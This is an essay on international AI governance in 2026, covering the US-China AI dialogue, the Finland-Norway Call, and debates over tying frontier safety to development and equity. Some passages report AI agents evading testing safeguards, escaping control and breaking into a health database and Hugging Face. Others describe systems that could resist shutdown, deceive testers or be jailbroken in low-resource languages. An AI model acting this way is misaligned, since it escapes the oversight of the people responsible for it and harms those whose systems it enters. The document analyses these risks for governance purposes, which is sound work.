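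In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the purpose of the dialogue was to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", ChinaTechNews.com reports. He expected the two sides to share testing methods and compare ways of keeping human judgment in command. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the governments agreed at the same time to speed up work on military crisis communications, which suggests they see the AI channel partly as a way to avoid dangerous misunderstandings.

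The arrangement leaves out a great deal. The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Neither government has explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The announced terms do not require companies to test models or delay their release, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. No third country takes part, so a government elsewhere facing an AI attack would depend on Washington or Beijing choosing to pass on a warning.

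Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Neither account mentions a session of the dialogue or a working incident channel, so it is unclear whether officials held the round they had promised for that month.

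The episode gives the stand-alone case some support. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, and Bessent said the competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. The two rivals kept one safety question apart from a commercial dispute, at least for a few days. But although the dialogue is separate from the development and equity agenda, it began within trade talks, and a serious breakdown over tariffs could interrupt it.

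### The Finland-Norway Call

On 21 September, a few days before the Washington announcement, Finland's president and prime minister and Norway's prime minister launched a short declaration with a wider membership and more specific demands. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. After noting that AI systems had recently evaded testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems, the signatories call for three things:

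- companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks;
- governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation;
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

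Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission signed the Call at its launch, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). The United States and China had not.

The Call deals only with frontier models, not with jobs, chatbots or faked images, but it also addresses equity. The signatories want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", and their second demand treats the ability to evaluate models as something every region should have. This is a small part of the development and equity agenda, chosen because it also serves safety, and the Call includes no funding for it.

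The Call also has no deadlines, does not define frontier AI or the thresholds, and commits its signatories only to "explore" an institution. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing but does not specify which government would require it. The absence of the two leading AI powers is a bigger weakness if supporters of a small club are right about who needs to agree. The United States and China have a channel with few stated obligations, while the governments asking for testing and verification mostly have no frontier developers to apply them to.

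### Legitimacy and self-interest

Critics say a small club has no right to make decisions that affect everyone. Most of the countries that Costa Rica's minister says have no meaningful part in the main discussions would have no seat in Track 1 either. The suggested list has no member from Africa or Latin America. It omits Kenya, even though Kenya was already in the network of AI safety institutes when the memo appeared.

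Velasco and colleagues take legitimacy seriously, defining it as broad recognition that a forum is fair, representative and entitled to decide. They say that members should qualify under open criteria that the group reviews from time to time, that Track 2 and the UN would bring in other countries' views, and that the results should address the concerns of the Global South. They also argue that the summits would complement the universal bodies in which poorer countries already have a seat.

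This is a reasonable defence of a group that talks, compares tests and regulates its own companies. It is weaker for a group that writes standards for the world, because the criteria favour countries that have AI and take no account of how exposed countries are to it. On 23 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. Australia would have a seat in Track 1, but most other countries with a health database would not.

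The other objection is that members would serve their own interests. Governments with leading AI companies could agree on tests that their own companies pass easily, or use safety as a reason to keep advanced AI from others. Some evidence supports this suspicion. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so one of the two parties to the dialogue regards staying ahead as a safety measure. In the two-track model, AI companies would also be present while governments discussed how to regulate them.

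Bessent himself replies that competition has nothing to do with an agreement to keep humans in charge of major military operations, since both sides want it. Supporters of a small club can extend this argument to accidents and engineered pandemics, which would hurt members along with everyone else, so members could be expected to keep the rules out of self-interest. The argument works for dangers that all members share, but it is much weaker for risks that fall mainly on outsiders or that a government would accept in order to stay ahead.

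Velasco and colleagues rely on procedure instead. A single host that sets the agenda may serve only its own national interests, so they would have the past, present and future hosts plan together, with a committee of Track 1 countries keeping a multi-year roadmap. That would limit any one member, but it couldn't stop the whole group from favouring itself. The Call comes closer to an answer by asking for independent evaluators and international verification, which would let people outside the club check what its members do. Neither the United States nor China has accepted that kind of checking in the terms of their dialogue.

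## The case for joining safety to development and equity

Supporters of bundling argue that letting a few governments write the rules for a danger everyone faces is unjust, rests on too narrow an idea of safety, and won't win other governments' support. Speakers often combine these arguments. On 23 September 2026 Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, made the point about justice when he told the Security Council that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He also warned that a safety agenda could become a way of shutting other countries out of the technology, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026). That possibility gives those countries a reason to resist the agenda. The two points support different kinds of bundling, and a person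 can accept one and reject the other.

### Justice

The argument from justice is that people who bear the risks of AI should share both the decisions and the benefits. An engineered pandemic could kill people in countries that have no AI companies, so their governments have a claim to be heard on how to prevent one. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that a technology affecting every state needs rules that every state has had a chance to shape, as Jahangir and Hendrix report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (2026). The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries' governments set up, made a similar argument in Geneva. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) calls talks on AI legitimate only if the Global South has "an equal voice" in them.

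Countries may end up following AI rules they had no part in writing. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of European Union rules to spread abroad. Governments elsewhere come under pressure to conform, even where their own agencies could not enforce the rules.

Exposure to a risk justifies a seat, access to test results and a chance to object, but it is a weaker reason for requiring consensus among 193 states. Consensus would give every government a veto, so any one of them could delay a rule on testing and endanger the same people the argument is meant to protect.

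The case for sharing benefits has a different basis. In a joint statement of July 2026, published by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026), two coalitions of civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, wrote that communities in the South supply badly paid labour for training models, along with minerals, land, energy and water, and get little in return. They want governments to apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements under which all states share a duty but richer states do more. For AI, rich countries would help pay for locally led infrastructure and models in the South. The coalitions also want a public facility to give researchers in developing countries computing power.

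That argument would be just as strong if frontier AI were perfectly safe, so it is a reason to pay but doesn't show that the money should come through a safety regime. The coalitions barely touch on catastrophic risk. Their proposed moratorium covers systems such as facial recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons, and they don't discuss loss of control or engineered pandemics.

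Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* that a disaster that kills large numbers of people in the Global South would be especially unjust if the technology behind it came from rich countries and mainly benefited them. Companies and their home countries would keep most of the benefits while others shared the harm. On that view, governments should deal with the risk and the benefits together, because poorer countries would be compensated partly for accepting the risk. This leaves open whether they should get money, a say, or stricter limits on the companies.

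### Harms that model tests miss

Liz Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and serves on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy, bases her argument on how risk is defined. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving its testers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how people and institutions use it. Her examples include credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens can't refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no appeal. A model could pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms.

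She also thinks the usual safety measures depend on other institutions. A transparency report can restrain a company if journalists read it, a regulator follows up and courts can impose penalties, but it may change nothing where those institutions are weak. The UN's Scientific Panel found that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources, and gave the example of machine translation turning "antibiotics" into "insecticides". Tests of frontier models rarely catch such errors because few of them cover the languages concerned.

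Orembo calls the fears about frontier models legitimate and does not ask testers to abandon them. She wants African institutions that can test imported systems in local languages and conditions. Africa's 54 countries differ too much in capacity for each to build its own laboratory, so she proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union. The institute would bundle safety with development and equity without requiring a single treaty or a single fund.

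One objection is that "safety" loses its meaning if it covers every harm AI can do. An institute responsible for everything from pandemics to loan applications would struggle to set priorities, and a government could present almost any digital project as safety work. Orembo's distinction partly answers this, because deployment risk doesn't include every harm from AI, and some of it is measurable. Testers can ask a model for medical advice in a neglected language, have clinicians who speak it check the answers, and report an error rate. But testing doesn't address all her examples. A welfare system without appeals needs an appeals body, which a testing laboratory can't supply. Calling this a safety problem draws attention to it, but administrative law would do more to fix it.

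A broad agenda can be precise if each item is specific. CADE's *Civil society read-out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request for prohibitions on mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal uses of AI, and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The list covers everyday and catastrophic harms, and each item could be the subject of a rule. But the most dangerous items may drop out when governments look for common ground. According to the UN Innovation Network, the co-chairs' areas of agreement after Geneva include protecting children from AI but leave out loss of control and the prevention of weapons of mass destruction.

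Leaving catastrophe out is also possible from the other direction. Okolo and Raji summarise the African Union's 2024 AI strategy, which sorts risks into four groups:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres' use of water;
- system-level risks, such as bias and breaches of data protection;
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI;
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

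As described, the strategy has no category for loss of control or engineered pandemics. Just as frontier testers may overlook harms that are common in Africa, African governments may miss rare dangers that could be much worse.

### What governments would get in return

The argument from support is a prediction that governments won't back rules that offer them nothing. The Group of 77 (2026), the largest coalition of developing countries at the UN, came close to this position in a joint statement with China, which Uruguay delivered in Geneva. The group endorsed safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight and accountability, but added that such principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that every country can implement them.

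There are two claims here, that governments need support to enforce safety rules and that they won't agree to the rules without it. A government with no one who can evaluate a model can't enforce a rule on evaluation, even if it agrees with the rule. The Group of 77 made this point explicitly, and it is hard to dispute. Whether governments would refuse to sign without support is much less certain. The Group asked for voluntary financing but did not make its backing for safety principles depend on receiving it. Kenya and South Africa signed the Finland-Norway Call without any promise of money, though the text was non-binding and signing it required little of them. A treaty with inspections or limits on AI development would be a harder test of governments' willingness to sign without support.

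The Group also said it would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gain access to knowledge, infrastructure, financing, technology and partnerships, a list that does not include better protection from catastrophe. Supporters of bundling could take this as evidence that a safety regime must deliver other benefits to hold these governments' interest, while opponents could take it as a warning that a safety regime under the Group's influence would give less priority to preventing catastrophe.

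### What governments said in 2026

Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This supports the claim that a regime about safety alone would leave governments' main request unanswered. It doesn't show that they would reject such a regime, since a government can want computing power most and still agree to warn its neighbours about accidents. ITU reported the ranking by type of participant, so it is unclear how much poorer countries influenced the governments' choice.

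The co-chairs' summary reflects that priority, calling for AI policy to build "capacity, not access alone" and describing sustained investment and cooperation as essential. CADE reports that "capacity" meant the ability to develop, shape and govern AI, and not only to use products made elsewhere. The co-chairs also concluded that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Supporters of bundling could therefore find their demands for both a say and resources in the summary, but nobody had to commit money to either.

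Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the General Assembly's debate in September, said 128 delegations had raised AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Dar's remarks at the Security Council that week show how a government can both support and distrust safety measures. Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, he said, but "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He said existing divides would widen if a few countries set the pace and restricted everyone else. He wanted open forums under the UN, and he praised the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative that has Pakistan as a founding member and gives governments an alternative if they feel excluded from a Western-led regime.

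Nigeria was more sceptical. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's speech, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Jahangir and Hendrix describe this as pushing back against what they call a risk-first approach. In the passage they quote, Shettima accepted that countries could use AI to wage war but also listed what it could do for health, education, farming and government. He was objecting to fear as the main guide to policy. This suggests that Nigeria would find a regime devoted entirely to catastrophe unattractive, though it isn't an argument for bundling.

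The Democratic Republic of Congo came closest to making the full case for bundling. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed the UN Dialogue and the proposed capacity-building fund, and warned that the digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide". Its foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in writing. Other governments wanted various things, as Jahangir and Hendrix's collection of speeches shows.

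| Government | What its speaker wanted |
|---|---|
| Argentina | No regulation in advance of harm, limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, and tax incentives |
| Bangladesh | Technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| India | The right of each nation to develop its own models and deployment strategies |
| South Africa | An African stake in shaping the rules, and more processing of the continent's minerals in Africa |
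| Türkiye | A UN convention on AI |

Adding a development package to a safety regime could not satisfy all of these governments. Argentina's president objected to the regulation itself, so more money for capacity would not address that. Türkiye's president wants more international law than any AI summit has produced.

Some of the speeches also raise the suspicion that governments use the language of equity to support their own industries. Congo's prime minister linked AI infrastructure to cobalt, which her country exports. South Africa's minister tied a role in AI rules to processing minerals at home. India wants its own models for national strength as much as for fairness. These are ordinary aims for a government, and Bessent's remarks about the American lead in AI show that rich countries also mix safety with industrial aims.

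Self-interest doesn't make the complaint about exclusion false. Congo can want to earn more from its cobalt and also be right that it had little part in writing the standards. The suspicion of self-interest does matter when negotiators decide what belongs in a safety agreement. A cobalt refinery would not help anyone test a model or contain an incident, so Congo would have to justify it on other grounds, such as its contribution to the AI industry.

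### Scholars from developing countries on catastrophic risk

The debate can give the impression that rich countries worry about catastrophe while poor ones worry about development. Several African researchers reject that division. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?*, took the possibility of a global AI catastrophe as their starting point. All three worked with the ILINA Program, a Nairobi research group on AI safety. They criticised other researchers for concentrating on the United States, China and Europe, and gave four reasons why countries elsewhere could affect the outcome:

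- Developers could train dangerous models on supercomputers or in cloud data centres in these countries. India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme.
- Many companies hire workers in these countries to rate models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- Skilled people there could modify openly released models. Developers in India contributed about 24% of the AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to a 2022 index, against 14% for developers in the United States.
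- Their governments have influenced earlier international rules on climate change and intellectual property.

The technical reasons apply to only a few countries. Much of the argument relies on India and Singapore, and Abungu excluded Singapore from the Global South in the 2024 paper with Iradukunda. The feedback argument may also weaken as companies replace human raters with AI ones.

Their evidence on modified models was mixed even at the time. Vicuna, a chatbot made by training an open model on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations, scored 92% of ChatGPT's quality with GPT-4 as judge. More targeted tests suggested that such imitations copied the larger model's style better than its abilities. But models trained on richer data, including explanations of the larger model's answers, did better.

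Their political reason applies more widely and gives the argument from support some of its best backing. Developing countries argued that cutting carbon would slow their growth and that public health mattered more than patents, and these claims affected how governments negotiated and applied international rules. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. Governments that believed this would probably resist limits on it.

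A brief on the South Centre's *AI Governance* page compares speeches from the UN's high-level week in September and finds that developing countries were much more positive about AI than rich ones. The South Centre sees this optimism as something to build on. But in the 2024 paper, Abungu and colleagues treat high public trust in AI as a weakness, because it could make people easier for AI systems to manipulate.

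In that paper, Abungu, Iradukunda and their co-authors argue that developing countries should worry about highly capable AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at economically valuable work. They expect such systems to make several existing problems worse. Automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour, autonomous weapons could make wars deadlier, and governments in countries with weak courts could use AI for surveillance and repression. They also fear mass manipulation and the further dominance of Western culture.

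Their last concern is mass death through loss of control, which in the worst case could mean human extinction. They consider extinction contrary to the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions. Their reasoning about how control could be lost is the same as that of many safety researchers elsewhere. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they want, but the reward may not capture their intentions, and human raters sometimes approve bad behaviour by mistake. A system that learned the wrong goal and could plan far ahead might resist being switched off or try to gain resources, since both would help it reach almost any goal.

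They doubt that poorer countries could protect themselves through domestic regulation. People can use a VPN to reach an online model that their government blocks, and the data centres running it may be abroad. At the end of 2024 they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its own society. So they want these governments to influence how companies develop highly capable AI. They recommend forming expert groups on highly capable AI, and coalitions to press the leading companies and Western governments.

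Their position supports part of the case for bundling. They list harms well beyond catastrophic risk, and they want poorer countries to have a say in how companies develop frontier AI. But they insist that concern about AI in general "will not suffice". On their account, a government that worked only on access and skills would miss the systems most likely to harm its people.

The two agendas can also conflict. The South Centre wants open-source AI so that countries can adapt it to their own languages and avoid dependence on a few companies. In the 2023 paper, Abungu and colleagues warn that people could turn openly released frontier models into dangerous ones. Smaller open models might satisfy the South Centre without creating that danger, but a safety regime might have to refuse a government that wanted open access to the most capable models.

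## The case for a narrow target that builds shared capacity

Supporters of the middle position accept that a safety regime will sometimes have to refuse what a government wants, so they look for things it can safely give. This approach has two versions, both limited to preventing catastrophe. In one, the safety work has other uses, just as a vaccination drive in a diagonal health programme also pays for nurses. In the other, countries that follow safety rules get trade, technology or money in return.

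### Safety work with other uses

A regional testing institute could lower the risk of misuse by testing the models people use in its region for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or explaining how to make a pathogen. That includes open models modified after release, which the original developer's tests don't cover. The same staff could tell a health ministry whether a diagnostic chatbot works well enough to buy.

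Orembo isn't alone in wanting such an institute for Africa. The University of Cape Town AI Initiative's *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* proposes one, along with tests in at least 25 African languages and a yearly African Union forum. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) makes a smaller request, that the Africa AI Council convene a temporary working group. Either body would be starting from very little, since Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) reports that only 26.8% of the states in one assessment showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

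The university also leads an African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* reports that a senior British official hoped it would become a "centre of gravity" for African research. UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub* describes research, policy work and training, with particular attention to harms such as faked content and disinformation that affect women and girls. These harms are serious but fall outside catastrophic risk. The Hub would fit the middle position only if its researchers also tested for the risk of engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks or loss of control.

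Southeast Asian governments have made more formal progress. Their regional association, ASEAN (2025), adopted a declaration setting up an AI Safety Network, whose secretariat will be based in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). The network's tasks include coordinating research and supporting national safeguards, but the declaration left ministers to work out how to pay for it, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

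The British and American institutes could help partner institutes and benefit themselves. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International* (2025) notes that both have limited capacity. If they gave partners early access to their evaluation methods, research results and possibly software, more people could work on the same problems without duplicating each other's work.

Tests in neglected languages also have two uses. If a model refuses dangerous requests in English but not in Hausa, someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask in Hausa and translate the answer. The everyday benefit could also be large. At an event transcribed in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman whose waters have broken. Some local languages describe this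 with a phrase that literally means "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. But a test of medical translation doesn't show whether a model will help someone make a weapon, so a funder who wants to know both has to pay for two sets of questions, though the tests can share speakers, computers and staff.

The event, at the New Delhi summit, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which links research groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Urvashi Aneja, whose Digital Futures Lab is a founding partner, said many countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She thinks civil society groups can notice harms that laboratory tests miss, because they work close to the people using AI. The network announced five projects for its first year:

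- benchmarks for AI in many languages;
- a classification of gender-related harms, as a basis for an incident database;
- guidance for governments buying AI;
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on labour markets;
- evaluations of AI tools for health workers.

None of the five deals with engineered pandemics or loss of control. A safety fund could pay the network to add tests for these risks, using the language speakers and methods it already has. Without such tests, the network's work is closer to Orembo's deployment risks than to the narrow target.

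Incident reporting could lower the risk of loss of control. If an office learns that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's records, it can warn other countries where people use the same model. The office could also collect the reports of fraud and bad medical advice that ordinary regulators need. But thousands of everyday complaints might bury reports of serious incidents, so those would need a separate, faster route.

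Cyber defence is the clearest example of capacity that reduces AI risk and that poorer countries need anyway. Better-protected networks are harder targets both for criminals using AI and for AI agents that escape control, like the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) puts the cost of a 2022 ransomware attack on more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies at around 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. The countries that pay for the defence would gain too, because attacks can spread across borders. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) makes this point, and a similar one about using AI to spot outbreaks in public health data.

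Wiaterek and colleagues go further and argue that lasting development depends on safety and isn't held back by it. They cite M-PESA, a Kenyan mobile-money service whose security reassured users, and the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. These examples support the view that people need to trust a technology and that planners need to consider local conditions. They are weak evidence that work on catastrophic risk would help development in the same way, because checking whether a frontier model deceives its testers wouldn't make anyone more willing to use mobile banking.

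### Certifying countries

In the second version, governments follow safety rules to get or keep something they want. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Their models include the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee aviation. The scheme would work like this:

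1. Governments, companies and other experts agree on minimum safety standards, which the organisation keeps up to date.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law. As an example, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than 1,000 specialised chips.
3. The organisation audits each country to see whether it has the right laws and can enforce them.
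4. Certified countries refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell those countries chips and models.
5. A country that stops meeting the standards loses its certificate and the trade that depends on it.

Choosing a threshold would be contentious. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes proposals ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations. Any figure would also need regular revision, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power.

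Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can be certified. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, so governments often leave it to others. Under this rule the punishment would happen by default, and a government would need to make an effort to avoid imposing it. But if a very large market left the scheme, others might follow.

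Most poor countries couldn't build an agency capable of inspecting AI companies. The organisation would therefore inspect companies for any government that asked, while that government remained responsible for imposing penalties. It would also lend experts to countries building their own regulators. There is a precedent in aviation, where specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train people in the Kyrgyz Republic after a 2016 audit. A shared inspection service should be cheaper than dozens of separate agencies, but the richer members would presumably have to pay for it.

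Trager and colleagues also want the organisation, or a separate one, to share safe AI technology. But certification alone mostly lets countries keep trade they already have, so it works more as a threat than as a reward. The threat would be serious for a country that exports software or hopes to host data centres, but weaker for one that exports copper and buys few chips, at least until its people came to depend on foreign models.

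There is some evidence that governments respond to this kind of pressure. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publicly lists countries with weak controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how much money laundering this prevented. An AI regime could likewise lead countries to pass good laws with little idea of whether they work.

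### Paying for compliance with benefits

Some supporters of benefit sharing want it purely for development, while others see it as a way to get countries to join safety agreements they might otherwise ignore. Dennis and colleagues compare options but don't draft a treaty or set penalties for breaking a deal. How much a provider could take back depends on the kind of benefit it has shared.

| What a country receives | Who might pay | What the provider could stop after a breach |
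|---|---|---|
| Computing power, training, data | Governments, philanthropists, international bodies, AI and cloud companies | Cloud access, quickly; chips already delivered and people already trained, hardly at all |
| Use of advanced AI | Governments, through subsidies or export loans; companies, through lower prices | Online access; not models whose weights are public |
| Money | AI companies, from profits; governments, from taxes, a joint fund or shares in AI companies | Future payments only |

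A deal built from these parts might give a country's universities free cloud computing. In return, its government would adopt the safety standards, require companies to report large training runs and agree not to pass high-risk models to countries outside the deal. The cloud provider would check the general type of work users were doing to see whether anyone was training a dangerous model. If a user was, the provider could suspend them and tell the government, and the country would lose its free computing if the government did nothing.

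*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that countries develop advanced AI together under a treaty, with a formal mechanism to distribute the benefits among members. This would tie benefit sharing more closely to safety by making it part of the same regime, but it would require the leading AI powers to give up far more than a cloud subsidy would.

The most useful benefit may be something other than AI, such as money. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access. Dennis and colleagues think money can be worth more to recipients than the same value in AI services because they can spend it on anything. That makes money attractive as payment, but it also means recipients need not spend any of it on building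 the capacity to enforce safety rules.

### Objections

Sharing AI could spread the danger the regime is meant to contain, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Dennis and colleagues accept that some forms of sharing could do more harm than good, because more people could misuse the technology and more developers might cut corners to compete.

The best reply is to share things that carry little risk: internet connections, money, AI built for a single task such as crop advice, and monitored online access to stronger models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate* (2025), whose authors include Bengio and Trager, argues that the danger of spreading harmful capabilities through joint safety research depends on the area of cooperation. Trager and colleagues think that officials could set a standard for whether a model gives instructions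 for terrorism without knowing much about how companies build it. They would leave inspection of the leading companies to those companies' own governments, so that fewer secrets reach international staff. Some risk would remain, because detailed knowledge of how people could misuse a model would help attackers as well as testers.

Poorer countries also have reason to doubt that the benefits will arrive. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's target for foreign aid in 2023. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with the excess going to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap. A country that plans around a promised benefit that never arrives could end up worse off than if nobody had offered it.

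Countries could protect themselves from broken promises by insisting that each new obligation start only after the matching benefit arrives. They could also favour benefits that would keep working if relations worsened, such as fibre-optic cables, over those the provider could cut off, such as cloud subscriptions. But lasting benefits give the provider less to withdraw if a country later breaks the rules.

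Another worry is that conditions amount to outside control. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, stress that countries develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, warned of AI systems that create dependency without building capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful government could exert such control. It could restrict trade in a technology, then offer to lift the restriction in exchange for concessions. Or it could wait until a country's public services relied on its AI, then threaten to cut off access.

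In reply, supporters can limit the conditions to what safety requires, which includes reporting large training runs but not buying cloud services from one company. Certification also leaves enforcement to each country's own authorities, and the same standards would apply to the United States and China. Trager and colleagues want countries without frontier AI to have seats on the board, but they also consider giving the most advanced states extra influence because those states might otherwise stay out. Weaker countries would then be accepting rules that stronger ones had more power to write, and the threat of losing chips would make it hard to refuse.

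Finally, "shared capacity" may just be a new name for ordinary safety spending. Critics in global health had a similar suspicion about "health system strengthening". A donor could fly officials to London for a week of lectures and call it capacity-building. The best safeguard is to ask who owns the equipment and employs the staff, whether the country's own ministries can request tests, and what will remain when the grant ends.

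The label can mislead in the other direction too. *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) advises researchers in those countries to study local questions, such as how AI affects informal workers, instead of copying safety research from elsewhere. That may be the most useful research for those countries, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A fund with a narrow target would have to reject such a project unless the applicants could name the catastrophic risk it lowers.

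## Who has to take part, and whether a package brings them in

A fund or a testing institute can bring a government into a safety regime only if the government wants what it offers. Some governments also matter far more than others. If the United States stayed out, American companies could keep building many of the world's most capable models under whatever rules they liked, even if many other countries signed. The case for bundling therefore depends on which countries the regime needs and whether a development package would attract them or put them off.

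### How linking issues can make or break a deal

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known cases of issue linkage seemed to involve countries trying to use their power in one area to get their way in another. Around 1970, for example, the Nixon administration pushed Japan into limiting its textile exports by tying the limits to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. But linkage can also work like trade. If two countries care most about different issues, each can give way on the one it cares less about, and both gain.

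In an example with invented numbers, three states are considering a set of safety rules and a development fund. Each state signs only if the agreement leaves it better off, and an agreement needs the signature of every state negotiating it.

| | Safety rules | Development fund | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| State B | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| State C | +1 | −2 | −1 |

If only A and B are negotiating, neither proposal passes alone. B loses 1 from the safety rules, perhaps because it would have to hire inspectors, and A loses 2 from the fund because it would have to contribute. Putting both proposals into one agreement gives each state a net gain of 3, which is the basic economic argument for bundling.

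The deal fails because State C rejects the package. It would have signed the safety rules alone, for a gain of 1, but the fund costs it 2. Sebenius (1983) made the general point in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding issues or parties can create or destroy room for agreement.

A could rescue the package by paying C's share of the fund, which would leave A with 1, B with 3 and C with 1. Or it could drop the fund and pay B 2 to sign the safety rules, which would leave A with 3 and the others with 1 each. The total gain is 5 either way, because the fund gives B exactly what it costs the other two. But A would prefer the payment and B the fund, so they could argue for a long time. B would also have a reason to exaggerate its dislike of the safety rules to get a larger payment.

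Arguments like these are one drawback of linkage. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, point out that early work on linkage also stressed transaction costs, meaning the time and effort it takes to reach a deal. Few officials know both model testing and aid budgets, and a dispute over one could delay agreement on the other.

Adding parties can sometimes make a deal easier to reach. Sebenius describes a buyer who is too cautious to meet a seller's price and brings in partners, so that each bears a small part of the risk. Governments could similarly share the cost of an uncertain project, such as a joint laboratory for testing models.

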